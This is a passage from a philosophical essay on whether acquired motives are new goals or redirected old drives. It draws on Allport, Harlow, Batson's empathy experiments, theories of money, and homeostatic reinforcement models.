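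Holt's joke is about the instinct writers, who could keep each instinct narrow because they were free to add another. Popper's drowning child shows the opposite fault in Freud, who could keep his list of drives short because almost any object could serve a drive. Either freedom lets a theory fit any behaviour, just as in the formal argument we could save the old drive by adjusting either the representation or the drive's strength.

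### Allport's case for new motives

Gordon Allport took the disagreement between the lists as evidence against all of them. If a few basic needs lay behind all adult motives, he thought, psychologists should have agreed on what they were. He proposed instead a theory he called functional autonomy, in which adult motives are "self-sustaining, contemporary systems". They grow out of earlier ones, as a tree grows from a seed, but the seed doesn't feed the grown tree. Any bond that remains between an adult's motive and its childhood origin is "historical, not functional".

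Allport took the mechanism largely from Robert Woodworth, who had written in 1918 that means can turn into ends. To satisfy hunger, a person must learn many preparatory steps, such as earning money and finding a shop. Each step initially matters only because it leads to the next. Allport explained that, with practice, people come to want some of these steps directly and go on wanting them when the original impulse is no longer involved. Woodworth didn't think that hunger, fear and sex fade away in adults, but he thought that even together they couldn't account for everything that motivates an experienced person.

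Allport's best-known example is a former sailor who came to love the sea while earning a living on it. He is now a rich banker in no danger of going hungry, but he longs for the sea more than ever. Another of his examples is a musician who mastered his instrument because somebody had sneered at his playing. Nobody sneers at it now, but he loves the instrument more than anything else in the world.

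Each of these cases counts against one particular explanation of the man's motive. Hunger can't explain the banker's longing for the sea, because eating doesn't dull it. But he might miss danger, the company of a crew, or being young, and Allport didn't rule these out. Nor did he rule out that the sneer still drives the musician, much as her father's praise may still drive the pianist.

Allport's example of a reluctant mother is stronger. She doesn't want her baby, and looks after it only because she fears the neighbours and the law and vaguely hopes that the child will support her in old age. Years later her son is a criminal who drains her savings. The neighbours criticise her for indulging him, and the law would let her give him up, but she sticks by him. Her original motives now give her reason to abandon him, so they can't be what keeps her loyal. Allport's good workman similarly can't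 bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards lose him money.

McDougall could have answered that the mother had a parental instinct all along, and that it took months of feeding and carrying the baby to engage it. This answer could also be tested, since it implies that practice at caring for something small and helpless should produce devotion more readily than the same amount of practice at, say, bookkeeping. Allport's principle gives no reason to expect a difference.

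Allport also collected experiments. In one, a researcher put collodion, a sticky solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and did so again four days later, which made the rats rub and clean their ears. A month after the start, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears much more than untreated rats did. In another study, rats that had learned a long, difficult path kept using it for a time after they had learned an easier one. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus stopped. A mollusc that burrows with the tides kept to its rhythm for several days in a laboratory.

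Probably none of these is a new goal. The rats' ears were already clean, so cleaning them achieved nothing, and a mollusc that burrows on schedule without a tide is following a rhythm. Allport was right that such behaviour has lost its connection with the old drive, but it may be habit. He also treated every proof that an alleged instinct was learned as evidence for functional autonomy, but a learned activity can still depend entirely on an old drive.

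### The objection from walking

McDougall attacked Woodworth's version of the idea in 1920. He argued that if practice turns means into motives, the skills people have practised most should have the greatest driving force. Adults have practised walking, speaking and dressing for decades, yet hardly anyone has a strong desire to do up buttons for its own sake. People walk to get to the shop and dress to go out, so the motive comes from somewhere other than the skill.

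Allport found the objection sound enough that he amended the principle. In his new version, a skill has driving force only while it is unfinished. A toddler who is learning to walk does it for its own sake, and a new driver wants to drive. Once the skill is automatic, the motive subsides and the skill becomes a tool for other purposes. Lasting interests such as art, science, religion and love persist because they "are never perfected", and the discontent this causes keeps people going.

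This looks like a good amendment by Lakatos's standard, because it explains McDougall's result and also implies things that McDougall hadn't mentioned. Interest in a skill should rise while a person is learning it and collapse when there is nothing left to learn. Children do lose interest in noughts and crosses once they can force a draw every time, while some chess players play all their lives. If someone invented a perfect method for playing chess that anybody could memorise, people who learned it should lose interest in chess too.

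But Allport weakened the amendment in a footnote, where he conceded that some people do like walking, talking or dressing for its own sake, and gave no rule for predicting who they would be. A defender of the amendment might also judge whether a skill is finished by whether the person is still interested in it. The pianist has played some of her pieces for forty years, and the defender could say she hasn't perfected them, since a pianist can always play a phrase a little better. If she lost interest in one of them, the defender could say she had perfected it. The amendment is testable only if someone else judges how much she has left to learn.

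Taken strictly, it also conflicts with several of Allport's own examples. The banker's longing for the sea is not an interest in a half-learned skill. Allport described smoking as partly a craving for the ritual of handling a cigarette, but someone who has smoked for twenty years has surely mastered that ritual. The rats weren't getting better at cleaning their ears. Either these cases aren't functional autonomy, or something besides incompleteness can sustain a motive.

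The amendment also creates what I think is a more serious difficulty for Allport. If all lasting interests are driven by unfinished tasks, an opponent can propose that they share a single source, an inborn wish to complete or master things. Allport thought no such general need was necessary, because an interrupted task creates its own tension. But he also described babies who throw down a spoon again and again. If babies already enjoy repeating and mastering what they do, the scholar's devotion to an unfinished problem may be the same drive with a new object.

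Freud's theory could explain even the discontent that Allport described. Freud held that no substitute fully satisfies a repressed drive, and that the gap between the satisfaction sought and the satisfaction obtained drives a person on. A painter who is never content with her pictures fits both accounts. To tell them apart, we could look at what relieves her discontent. If Allport was right, solving the problem she is working on should relieve it, at least until she notices the next one, whereas on Freud's account the solution should make little difference.

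Critics pressed Allport on why some activities become independent of their origins and others don't. Peter Bertocci argued in a long 1940 critique that inborn urges persist beneath adult motives, and Allport replied the same year. In 1942 David McClelland suggested that supposedly autonomous motives might be old learning that was slow to die out. An animal that has often found food at the end of a path may keep taking the path after the food has gone. This suggestion could be proved wrong, because it implies that the motive will eventually fade. Allport's experiments had not settled whether it would. He admitted that the study of the rats' ears didn't show whether the cleaning was permanent.

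Allport later put more weight on the kind of motive involved. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote his 1961 definition, which counts an acquired motive as autonomous if its tensions "are not of the same kind as the antecedent tensions" from which it grew. To apply this definition, we need a way to decide when two tensions are of the same kind. The wish to play a phrase well differs in kind from a toddler's wish to stack one more block if we classify them by their objects, but we could also classify both as wishes for mastery, which would make them the same kind.

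### Monkeys, puzzles and windows

By the 1940s many American psychologists, led by Clark Hull, had replaced the long lists of instincts with a short list of bodily drives such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. They held that an animal learned to want anything else only because it had accompanied the relief of one of these drives. This version of the old-drive view was the most open to refutation, because its defenders had said which drives they meant and what satisfied them. An experimenter could therefore keep an animal fed and safe and see whether it still learned anything.

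Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported such an experiment in 1950. They used eight rhesus monkeys and a mechanical puzzle, a hasp held shut by a hook and a pin. Four of the monkeys had the assembled puzzle in their cages for twelve days and learned to take it apart efficiently, though they got no food or other reward for opening it. When the experimenters later put food in the puzzle, the monkeys made more mistakes. In another experiment published that year, Harry Harlow gave two monkeys a puzzle with six devices, and they were still working on it after ten hours.

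Robert Butler (1953) shut monkeys in a box with two doors, one marked with a blue card and the other with a yellow one. If a monkey pushed the correct door, it opened and the monkey could look out at the laboratory for 30 seconds. The other door stayed locked. The monkeys learned which colour to push and kept pushing, with no reward except the view. When Butler later varied what they could see, they opened the door more often for another monkey or a toy train than for an empty chamber.

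One way to defend the short list of drives was to say that the monkeys were anxious. An unfamiliar place might frighten an animal, and looking around would reduce the fear by showing it that nothing was wrong. Exploration would then be motivated by an old drive, the avoidance of pain. Experimenters could test this explanation. If it was right, fear should make animals explore more, and they should stop once a thing was familiar. But when K. C. Montgomery and a colleague frightened rats inside a maze in 1955, the rats explored less. And Harlow's monkeys kept returning to a puzzle that had been in their cages for days. One could still suppose that some anxiety lingered, but by then the only evidence for it was the behaviour it was meant to explain.

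The other way was to add a drive. Harlow proposed a manipulation drive, Butler a drive for visual exploration, and others wrote of curiosity. Adding a new drive for each thing that monkeys do looks like the instinct lists again, but some of the proposals could be tested. If the desire to look around resembles hunger, going without a view should strengthen it. Butler tested this in 1957 by confining monkeys for different periods before he let them open the window, and found that they generally opened it more after a few hours without a view. Calling visual exploration a drive was therefore informative, because it led to a prediction that the experiment could have refuted.

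Robert White reviewed this work in *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959) and objected to using the word "drive" so broadly. Hunger arises from a lack in the body and ends in a definite act, eating, which relieves it, but exploring has no comparable lack or climax. A monkey that looks out of a window is also increasing its stimulation, whereas Hull's followers thought reward came from reducing it. White argued that exploration, manipulation and much of children's play belong together as ways of learning to deal with one's surroundings. He called the motive behind them effectance, and its satisfaction a feeling of efficacy, the sense of having had an effect on something.

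The experiments with monkeys refuted Hull's short list of drives about as clearly as anything in psychology gets refuted, but they did little to support Allport. Effectance is inborn, so it counts as an old drive, whatever White called it. Someone who believes that all motives are old drives can accept White's whole argument and add effectance to the list. They can then explain the pianist's solitary evenings by effectance, which is harder to rule out than hunger because people can get a feeling of efficacy from nearly anything they do well.

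Effectance could also be stretched to explain any behavior unless we specify what would show that it isn't at work. White's theory suggests that having an effect should matter to the player. If the pianist discovered that her digital piano had been silently correcting her mistakes, she should lose interest if she wanted efficacy, but might leave the correction on if she only wanted to hear the music.

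### Does everyone want status?

The same dispute has resurfaced on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, where the old drive in question is status. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre accepts the familiar point that natural selection didn't make people care about spreading their genes, but argues that it did make many of them care about status. Status can come from money, technical skill or success in war, yet people recognise it and spend decades pursuing it. They even seek it on internet forums where they can't see each other's faces.

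A commenter objected that Tyre was judging reproductive fitness and status by different standards. Fitness is precisely defined, so we notice when people fail to pursue it. Status is vague, and if it covers both seeking a high position and associating with those who have one, many pursuits will count as status-seeking. The commenter mentioned people who put huge effort into video-game characters, or who attach themselves from a distance to Taylor Swift or LeBron James, with little real-world benefit. These could be failures to pursue status, but a loose enough definition would count them as successes. Tyre had already raised this worry in a footnote, asking whether status only seems to have survived the move to modern life because we now define it as whatever survived.

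In *The futility of status and signalling*, Ape in the coat goes further and compares status to phlogiston, the substance chemists once used to explain fire. According to the status theory, people who buy luxuries are showing off their status, and people who don't buy them are also seeking status by showing that they have no need to. Robin Hanson's version is even harder to contradict. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2009), he writes that humans are built not to notice most of their own status moves, and so attribute them to other motives. He may be right, since people often misjudge why they act. But this means we can't refute the theory by asking people about their motives, so its defenders need to offer another way to test it.

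Another user, Razied, offered a test. Somebody who wants status should be very annoyed if a manager presents their idea at a meeting without crediting them, and should mention their own achievements now and then. If they do neither, that is evidence that they aren't seeking status. Ape in the coat accepted this for the modest claim that status is one motive among several, and aimed the complaint at the claim that all behaviour is status seeking. By Razied's test, the pianist who plays through headphones and tells nobody is probably not playing for status. Someone could reply that she is seeking status in her own eyes. But the predictions about credit and boasting don't apply to that kind of status, and unless other predictions replace them, the reply is as empty as explaining thumb-twiddling by a thumb-twiddling instinct.

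Steve Byrnes, an AI researcher, suggests replacing the desire for status with a narrower drive. In his account, a person finds it rewarding when somebody else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good while thinking about them or dealing with them. The reward then spreads to similar situations, such as conversations online. Much of the time this drive would produce the same behaviour as a desire for status, but Byrnes notes that the behaviour can differ, and raises the possibility that people will become addicted to flattering digital companions. A chatbot's praise gives its user no standing with anyone. If people who want to be admired settle for that praise anyway, this favours Byrnes's drive, and if they find it worthless because no one else will ever know, it favours a desire for status.

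## Would the new goal disappear without the old drive?

The example of weakening the pianist's wish for approval suggests a general test. Imagine the old drive is gone altogether, and ask whether the pursuit would stop. If it would, the pursuit is the old drive redirected. Philosophers call this a test of counterfactual dependence, meaning that her playing depends on the wish if she would not play without it.

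But "without it" is ambiguous. She might never have had the wish, she might lose it now, or she might keep it and discover that playing doesn't satisfy it. These cases lead to different predictions, and people who argue about motives often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

### Three ways to be without a drive

If the pianist had never cared what her parents thought, she would have skipped her practice at seven and would not play now. We can call this the history test, because it shows where a pursuit came from. Neither side disputes that in her case.

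Researchers can't raise the same child again without a given drive, so the closest test is to study children too young to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, revised 2025) describes experiments in which children of about 18 months crossed a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped, even when it meant leaving a new toy and even when no parent was there. Children seem to start managing their reputations in sophisticated ways only later, so a wish to look good probably didn't produce this helping, though earlier rewards might have.

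The removal test instead supposes that the pianist, who has wanted approval all her life, loses that wish overnight. We can then judge from what she does the next day whether her playing still depended on it.

In the belief test, she still wants approval but learns that playing no longer brings it. Perhaps she has been playing for a neighbour she believed was listening through the wall, and she finds out that the flat next door has been empty since spring. If she stops playing and takes up baking for the church fair, playing was a means to approval.

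| Why she plays | If she had never had the wish | If she lost the wish now | If she learned that playing earns no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a means to approval | Never starts | Stops | Stops |
| Because playing itself engages the wish | Never starts | Stops | Carries on |
| Because music is a new goal | Never starts | Carries on | Carries on |

A remapped drive needn't involve any belief about consequences. If playing a hard passage cleanly gives her the pleasure that praise once gave, the news about the empty flat won't trouble her, because she never thought anyone was listening. So a pursuit that survives the belief test is not a means to the old end, but an old drive may still motivate it. Only the removal test can distinguish that case from a new goal. It is also by far the hardest test to perform on a person, and most of the evidence about human motives comes from belief tests.

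The belief test distinguishes what philosophers call instrumental desires from ultimate ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire is instrumental if practical reasoning produces or sustains it, as when I want one thing, believe that another will get it for me, and so come to want the other. An ultimate desire is neither produced nor sustained this way. Under this definition, if reasoning about her parents once produced the pianist's desire to play, that desire would remain instrumental forever, even if the reasoning no longer sustained it. The belief test therefore needs a narrower definition, in which a desire is instrumental only if such reasoning sustains it now.

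### Egoism as a precedent

Psychological egoism is the claim that everything people ultimately want is some benefit to themselves. Thomas Hobbes held, for example, that nobody gives anything away except for his own good. An egoist treats every motive as a form of one old drive, self-interest, much as someone might treat the pianist's love of music as a wish for approval. Philosophers have argued against egoism for centuries, and psychologists have tried to test it since the 1970s.

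In sermons published in 1726, Joseph Butler argued against egoists that appetite comes before pleasure. A hungry man enjoys a meal but would not enjoy swallowing a stone, because he has an appetite for food and none for stones. If the appetite went, the pleasure would go with it. Butler also gave the example of a vengeful man, who may ruin himself to harm his enemy and certainly isn't acting out of concern for the enemy.

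In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson replied that Butler had explained where the pleasure of eating comes from but not what sustains the appetite for food. The pleasure may follow from the appetite, but the appetite may itself follow from an earlier wish for pleasure and the belief that food supplies it.

Joel Feinberg criticized the reasons people give for egoism in an essay that grew out of teaching materials from 1958. He granted that all my desires are mine, but said it doesn't follow that they are all about me. He retold a story in which Abraham Lincoln argued on a coach journey that all men act selfishly, then stopped the coach to save some piglets from drowning. Lincoln insisted that this too was selfish, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg answered that leaving the piglets could disturb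 Lincoln's peace of mind only if he already cared about them.

Feinberg also asked what egoists mean when they claim that people want only satisfaction. If satisfaction means getting what one desires, then people desire to get what they desire, and the account never identifies anything they want. This objection works against egoists who define pleasure as the fulfilment of desire, but not against those who mean a feeling, like warmth. An egoist could also answer the point about the piglets by supposing that their squealing upset Lincoln the way a car alarm would, and that he had no concern for their welfare. Butler and Feinberg showed that feeling good after a kind act is not evidence of a selfish motive, but it would take an experiment to find out whether Lincoln would have driven on if he could have forgotten the noise.

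### Batson's experiment with Elaine

Daniel Batson and colleagues ran something close to that experiment in 1981. Each of 44 female students watched what she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while doing a task. It was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. After two rounds, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the student watching whether she would take Elaine's place.

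The researchers varied how easily the women could escape. They told some that if they refused, they could leave, and others that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more rounds. They also varied empathy, by which Batson meant feelings such as sympathy, tenderness and compassion for someone in need. Each woman read Elaine's supposed answers to a questionnaire about values and interests. Earlier work suggested that people feel more for those who resemble them, so the answers closely matched the woman's own in the high-empathy condition and clashed with them in the low-empathy one.

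These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

The experiment relies on people switching to an easier means to the same end when they have one. Watching Elaine is unpleasant, and someone who only wants the unpleasantness to stop can either take the shocks for her or leave. Leaving is less unpleasant than being shocked, so that person should help only when leaving is difficult. The low-empathy women behaved this way. The high-empathy women mostly helped even when they could walk out, as we would expect if they wanted Elaine's suffering to end and not just to stop watching it.

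With 11 women in each group, the low-empathy figures amount to two people and seven people, which is weak evidence for a theory of human nature. But Batson's group ran six experiments on this question, with different victims and different ways of escaping, and the pattern usually held. To test its limits, they also warned participants that the shocks would be clearly painful, and even people who reported a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. Batson's group had expected this, since a wish to help can be ultimate and still be weaker than the fear of pain.

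This was a belief test, because the experimenters changed only whether helping was the easiest way to relieve distress. The women's aversion to distress stayed at full strength. An ultimate desire to help Elaine also wouldn't have to be new. It could be an ancient tendency to care for the young, extended to a student on a screen. McDougall would have attributed it to the parental instinct. If Batson is right, the egoist's list of drives is too short, but it doesn't follow that anyone has acquired a new goal.

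Another of the group's experiments, published in 1986, is closer to the pianist and her headphones. It tested whether people help because they fear what others will think if they refuse. Participants read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and could offer to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody would know if they declined, while others expected both Janet and the experimenter to find out. Participants who had been asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than the others, whether or not anyone would know. So fear of disapproval doesn't explain why empathy led to helping, at least in this experiment.

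### Can the egoist recover?

Critics of the Elaine experiment suggested that leaving the room might not end the distress. If my mother were in agony and I walked out, I would go on thinking about her all evening. If the high-empathy women expected to keep thinking about Elaine and the low-empathy women didn't, egoism would predict the results Batson found. This defence of egoism assumed that the high-empathy women didn't see leaving as an escape, which other researchers could test. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues varied how easy people thought it would be to put the victim out of their minds. People who felt more empathy still helped more, even when they expected to forget the victim easily.

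Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. They gave participants a harmless pill and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so helping could not improve it. Empathic participants who believed this helped less, as the theory predicts. Two years later, Batson's group ran another belief test on the same drive and got the opposite result. They led people to expect that something else would soon improve their mood, and those who felt empathy still helped at a high rate, although on Cialdini's account they no longer needed to.

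In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that empathic people feel at one with the person in need. If they no longer distinguish themselves from that person, then helping the person is helping themselves. This is a pure form of remapping, because self-concern stays the same while more comes to count as "self". The researchers measured oneness by asking people to choose among pairs of overlapping circles and to rate how far they would use the word "we" to describe themselves and the other person. They concluded that oneness, not empathy, led to helping.

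Someone who took Elaine to be herself should expect to feel the shocks and be puzzled when she didn't. Doris and colleagues make the related point that two people may be "the same" in the sense of being alike, but the egoist explanation works only if they are one person. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is, in this sense, the same person as the pensioner who will spend the money. Neither the circles nor the word "we" shows that anyone holds such a strange belief about another person. Batson's group also repeated the work after correcting what it saw as faults in the method, and found that empathy did contribute to helping. A larger, preregistered study from 2018, with 680 online participants, strongly confirmed that empathy and helping go together. Egoists can accept this, since they dispute only the motive for helping.

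Sober and Wilson thought that such experiments would never settle the matter, because an egoist could always find another internal reward. They turned to evolution instead. To rescue her child, a parent who cares only about her own pleasure and pain must notice the danger, feel or foresee distress, and believe that a rescue will relieve it. A parent who wants the child safe for its own sake needs only to notice the danger. The egoistic process has more steps that can fail, so natural selection, which favours parents who reliably protect their young, probably produced some ultimate concern for children.

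Stephen Stich criticized this argument in 2007. Sober and Wilson assumed that the belief linking the child's safety to the parent's relief is an ordinary one, which she could lose through bad evidence or bad reasoning. But evolution might have built in that belief and isolated it from her other beliefs, so that no evidence could change it. An egoistic parent would then be as reliable as an altruistic one. She would also pass every belief test. Even if we offered her a pill that guaranteed a calm evening whatever happened to the child, the sealed belief would still make her attempt a rescue. Only removing her aversion to distress would reveal her ultimate goal. However, it is unclear why the sealed link should count as a belief if it never responds to evidence and affects only whether she helps.

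In the most recent assessment, Doris and colleagues judge that Batson has made strong cases against several egoistic explanations but has not established altruism. Many people believe in a God who sees what no experimenter can and who may punish the unhelpful, so sealed envelopes don't remove their fear of punishment. That fear might also explain why people helped Elaine when they were free to leave. Comparing believers with atheists could begin to test this. People may also help because they ultimately want to follow a rule, which is neither egoism nor altruism, or out of habit, which need not involve any ultimate desire.

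### Money as a tool and as a drug

Almost everyone wants money, but as Lea and Webley observe in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), it is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for humans to have evolved an instinct for it. People from societies without money also take to it quickly when they move to places that use it. Lea and Webley compare two explanations for why people want money. In Tool Theory, people want it only because, and only so far as, they can exchange it for other things. In Drug Theory, money acts on the mind as saccharin acts on the tongue. Saccharin tastes sweet because it triggers a response that evolved for sugar, but it supplies no energy.

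Lea and Webley conclude that Tool Theory can't explain everything and that Drug Theory has to supplement it. In their view, the instincts that money exploits include those for trading favours and playing with objects. They cite brain scans in which the prospect of immediate money activated regions associated with immediate reward, even though participants received the money as tokens for an online bookshop and would have to wait days for anything they bought. They argue that if people valued the tokens purely as a means to books, the regions for delayed reward should have responded instead. But the brain may be responding to a stored estimate of what money is worth, which is compatible with money having started out as a tool.

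The three tests help classify these theories. If Tool Theory is right, a woman with a drawer full of French francs should have lost interest in them in 2012, when the Bank of France stopped exchanging the last notes. If she still likes to count them, Drug Theory may explain why, but in that case she should stop if she lost her instincts for trade and play. If the francs had become a goal in their own right, as Allport thought money could, she would keep counting them even without those instincts.

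Lea and Webley nevertheless class Allport's theory as a Drug Theory because, they argue, the desire for money grew out of more basic motives and "presumably acts on the brain in the same way" as the comforts it buys. Allport agrees about the origin, but the second reason assumes an answer to the question he raised. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that money gains its power by being paired with food, warmth and other rewards. Lea and Webley count this as a Drug Theory if the pairing is a mere association, but note that a cognitive psychologist would see the same facts as a case of Tool Theory. They also grant that, with enough ingenuity, one could stretch either metaphor to cover everything the other explains.

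The commentary *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) argues that the distinction doesn't separate cases well enough to be useful, because it is unclear how it applies even to sex, food and drugs themselves. In *What good are facts?*, Ainslie (2006) agrees that money has an emotional value beyond the goods it buys, but sees no need to trace that value to instincts for altruism or play.

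Barbara Briers and colleagues proposed in *Hungry for money* (2006) that the modern desire for money derives from the desire for food, which is a bolder and more testable claim. In their first study, hungry people were less likely than well-fed ones to donate to charity. In their second, people who could smell food in the room gave away less money in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Hunger for Money*, the smell was of baked brownies, and none of these people was hungry. In the third, the effect ran the other way, and people's desire for money affected how many M&M's they ate in a taste test, but only if they weren't watching their weight.

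If all three findings are sound, the desires for food and money influence each other, but this is far from showing that one is a form of the other. A hungry person might keep her money because she is about to buy lunch, which is Tool Theory's explanation, or because hunger makes her less generous with everything. It would help to know whether hungry people are just as ungenerous with their time. The well-fed participants presumably still wanted money, so the removal test might have counted against the proposal if anyone had been able to run it.

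Later work from the same lead author favours the more modest explanation. Briers and Laporte (2009), in *Empty pockets full stomachs*, found that being short of money, or thinking about it, made people want more calories but did not make them want other goods more. They attributed this to what money can buy rather than to any primary reward in money itself. Briers and Laporte (2013), in *A Wallet Full of Calories*, linked financial dissatisfaction to a desire for energy-rich food in five further experiments.

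No one seems to have independently replicated the 2006 studies, and attempts to replicate related research give reason for caution. *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?* (2015) reports that large replications of four experiments on reminders of money together found practically no effect. *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value* reports mixed results from replications of 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity. Neither project directly tested the link between hunger and money.

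### When removing the drive gives the wrong answer

Suppose somebody did manage to remove a drive cleanly. The result could still mislead in either direction.

A pursuit can survive the loss of the drive behind it because another motive takes over, so its survival doesn't prove that the old drive wasn't sustaining it. When a hospital loses mains power, a generator keeps the lights on, but the mains had been powering them until then. If the pianist's wish for approval vanished, her wish for mastery might sustain her playing in the same way. Her total hours at the piano wouldn't reveal the change, but what she plays and when might. She might drop her father's favourite waltzes and start on studies that are slightly too hard for her, or leave the piano for a week and then return to it.

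With money, several motives may always be at work. Skinner argued that when a token has been paired with many different rewards, its power no longer depends on the lack of any one of them. A well-fed man still wants money because he may be cold tomorrow. If only his hunger is removed, he will work as hard as before, and the same is true of thirst, cold or loneliness. Each experiment would seem to show that his desire for money is independent of the drive removed. But together they wouldn't show that it is independent of all of them, because it might collapse if they were all removed at once.

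Removing them all at once causes the opposite problem. A man without hunger, thirst, fear or any interest in company would probably stop seeking money, but he would probably stop doing everything else too. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter reported that mice they had engineered to lack dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in movement and motivation, barely moved or ate and died within weeks unless the researchers restored it. If the pianist lost her dopamine, she would stop playing, but that would not show that she had been playing for the sake of dopamine. Some drives may likewise be necessary for an agent to pursue anything.

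Comparing several activities guards against this mistake. If she gives up the piano, the garden and the crossword in the same week, she may have lost something that all action requires. If she gives up the piano and stops fishing for compliments but still does the crossword, the wish for approval seems to have supported the piano in particular. The comparison works less well for broad drives. Effectance, the wish to have an effect on things, might motivate all three activities, so losing it would stop them all, just as losing a precondition of action would.

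Removing the old drive could also impair something else. A drug that dulled her concern for other people's opinions might make her drowsy or give her a tremor. She would then play less because of the side effect, and we would wrongly conclude that she had been playing for approval. Injuries and illnesses that remove a drive are usually even less selective.

### Would a more precise intervention help?

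In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward describes the conditions an ideal manipulation must meet. In the pianist's case, the manipulation must change the strength of her wish for approval. It must control that strength completely, so that a kind letter from her sister can't restore the wish halfway through. It must affect her playing only through the wish, which rules out the drug that makes her hands shake. And it must not coincide with anything else that affects her playing, so it can't happen in the week the piano is away for repair. A manipulation that met these conditions would solve the problem of collateral damage.

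Woodward's method would deal with backup motives only in part. It allows us to hold other causes steady while we change one. To find out whether hunger supports a man's desire for money, we could arrange for his money to buy only food. Then warmth and company couldn't sustain the desire, and if hunger supports it, it should rise and fall with his hunger. For the pianist, we would have to stop the wish for mastery from taking over when approval goes. But we can hold steady only the motives we have thought of. Batson's group ruled out one selfish motive after another, and critics could still propose fear of divine punishment.

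To deal with preconditions, we need a further idea, which Woodward developed in 2010. A radio has an on-off switch and a tuning dial. Both affect what we hear, but the switch only determines whether there is any sound, while each position of the dial selects a different station. Dopamine is like the switch for the pianist's playing. If her desire for approval is more like the dial, then changing whose approval she wants should change what she plays. Suppose she comes to care less about her father's opinion and more about that of a friend who loves jazz. If she drifts from waltzes to jazz, even though she doesn't expect the friend to hear her, her desire for approval helps determine what she plays as well as whether she plays. If she keeps playing waltzes no matter whose approval she wants, that desire at most determines whether she plays.

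Refining the method cannot settle what counts as the wish for approval. If the wish includes any pleasure she gets from a clean run, then removing it takes away her enjoyment of playing by definition, and her stopping would prove nothing. If it includes only the wish for praise from living people, then removing it leaves her father's imagined voice in place, and she may keep playing even though an old drive still motivates her. Woodward's approach requires that we could, at least in principle, change the drive without changing her other motives, so someone has to decide what belongs to the drive before the intervention. In practice, experimenters usually settle for satisfying a drive for a few hours, which quiets it but doesn't remove it.

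## Does the new goal outlast satisfaction of the old drive?

Laboratory rats often continue a new pursuit after the old drive is satisfied, though sometimes only for a few minutes. An animal can do this for several reasons, and having acquired a new goal is only one of them.

To run the test, we satisfy the old drive and see whether the candidate goal weakens. Suppose the pianist's friends compliment her so much over her birthday weekend that by Sunday night she changes the subject when someone starts another compliment. If she plays to get approval, or if playing a hard passage cleanly satisfies the same wish as praise, the piano should attract her less on Monday. If she plays as much as usual, that is some evidence for a new goal.

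Satisfying a drive is far easier than removing it. A bowl of food will satisfy a rat's hunger. But the drive comes back, and an agent may prepare for that. A woman who has just eaten a large lunch still buys food for dinner. She shops despite satiation (the temporary satisfaction of a drive), but she doesn't want groceries for their own sake.

### What it means to satisfy a drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a model that makes the idea of satisfaction precise. Each bodily quantity that an animal must keep steady, such as its blood sugar or temperature, has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive is the animal's distance from its set points:

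D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the animal's bodily state, hᵢ is the present level of quantity i, and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive grows with distance. (This D measures a lack, whereas the D in the earlier formal argument measured attraction.) If an outcome changes the animal's state from H to H + K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

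r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If a rat needs only food, and n = 4 and m = 2, its drive is the square of the distance. Each pellet supplies one unit of food.

| Units short of the set point | Drive before the pellet | Drive after the pellet | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 81 | 19 |
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A pellet is worth 2d − 1 to a rat that is d units short, so its value falls steadily as the rat fills up. At the set point, one more pellet is slightly unpleasant. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the one-variable model to the appetite for salt and draws the same conclusion. A rat that runs through a maze only for the pellet at the end, and takes account of how full it is, should have no reason to run once it reaches the set point.

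But the model also allows an old drive to produce behaviour when the animal lacks nothing. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a distinctive signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. Their temperature was at its set point when the signal came, but the response still served the old need to keep it there. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn to take actions in advance, such as pressing a lever for warmth after a signal that cold is coming.

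Satisfying one drive can also strengthen another's influence. Suppose a rat is 3 units short of water and a drink would reduce that to 2. With the same n and m, the drink is worth 5 if the rat has eaten, but only about 1.9 if it is also 4 units short of food. If the maze has a water bottle at the end as well as a pellet, the rat might run more eagerly after a meal. An experimenter who overlooked the bottle might conclude that running had become a goal in its own right.

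Animals eat very tasty food even when they are full. To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin add to the reward a term, T, that doesn't depend on the drive. If T is 3, a pellet at the set point is worth 2 instead of −1, and the rat eats it. T resembles N, the extra value we used earlier to redescribe a remapped drive as a new goal. But a rat may like sugar without having learned to. So if an animal still pursues something when full, some of that thing's value may come from a source other than hunger, but the source need not be new.

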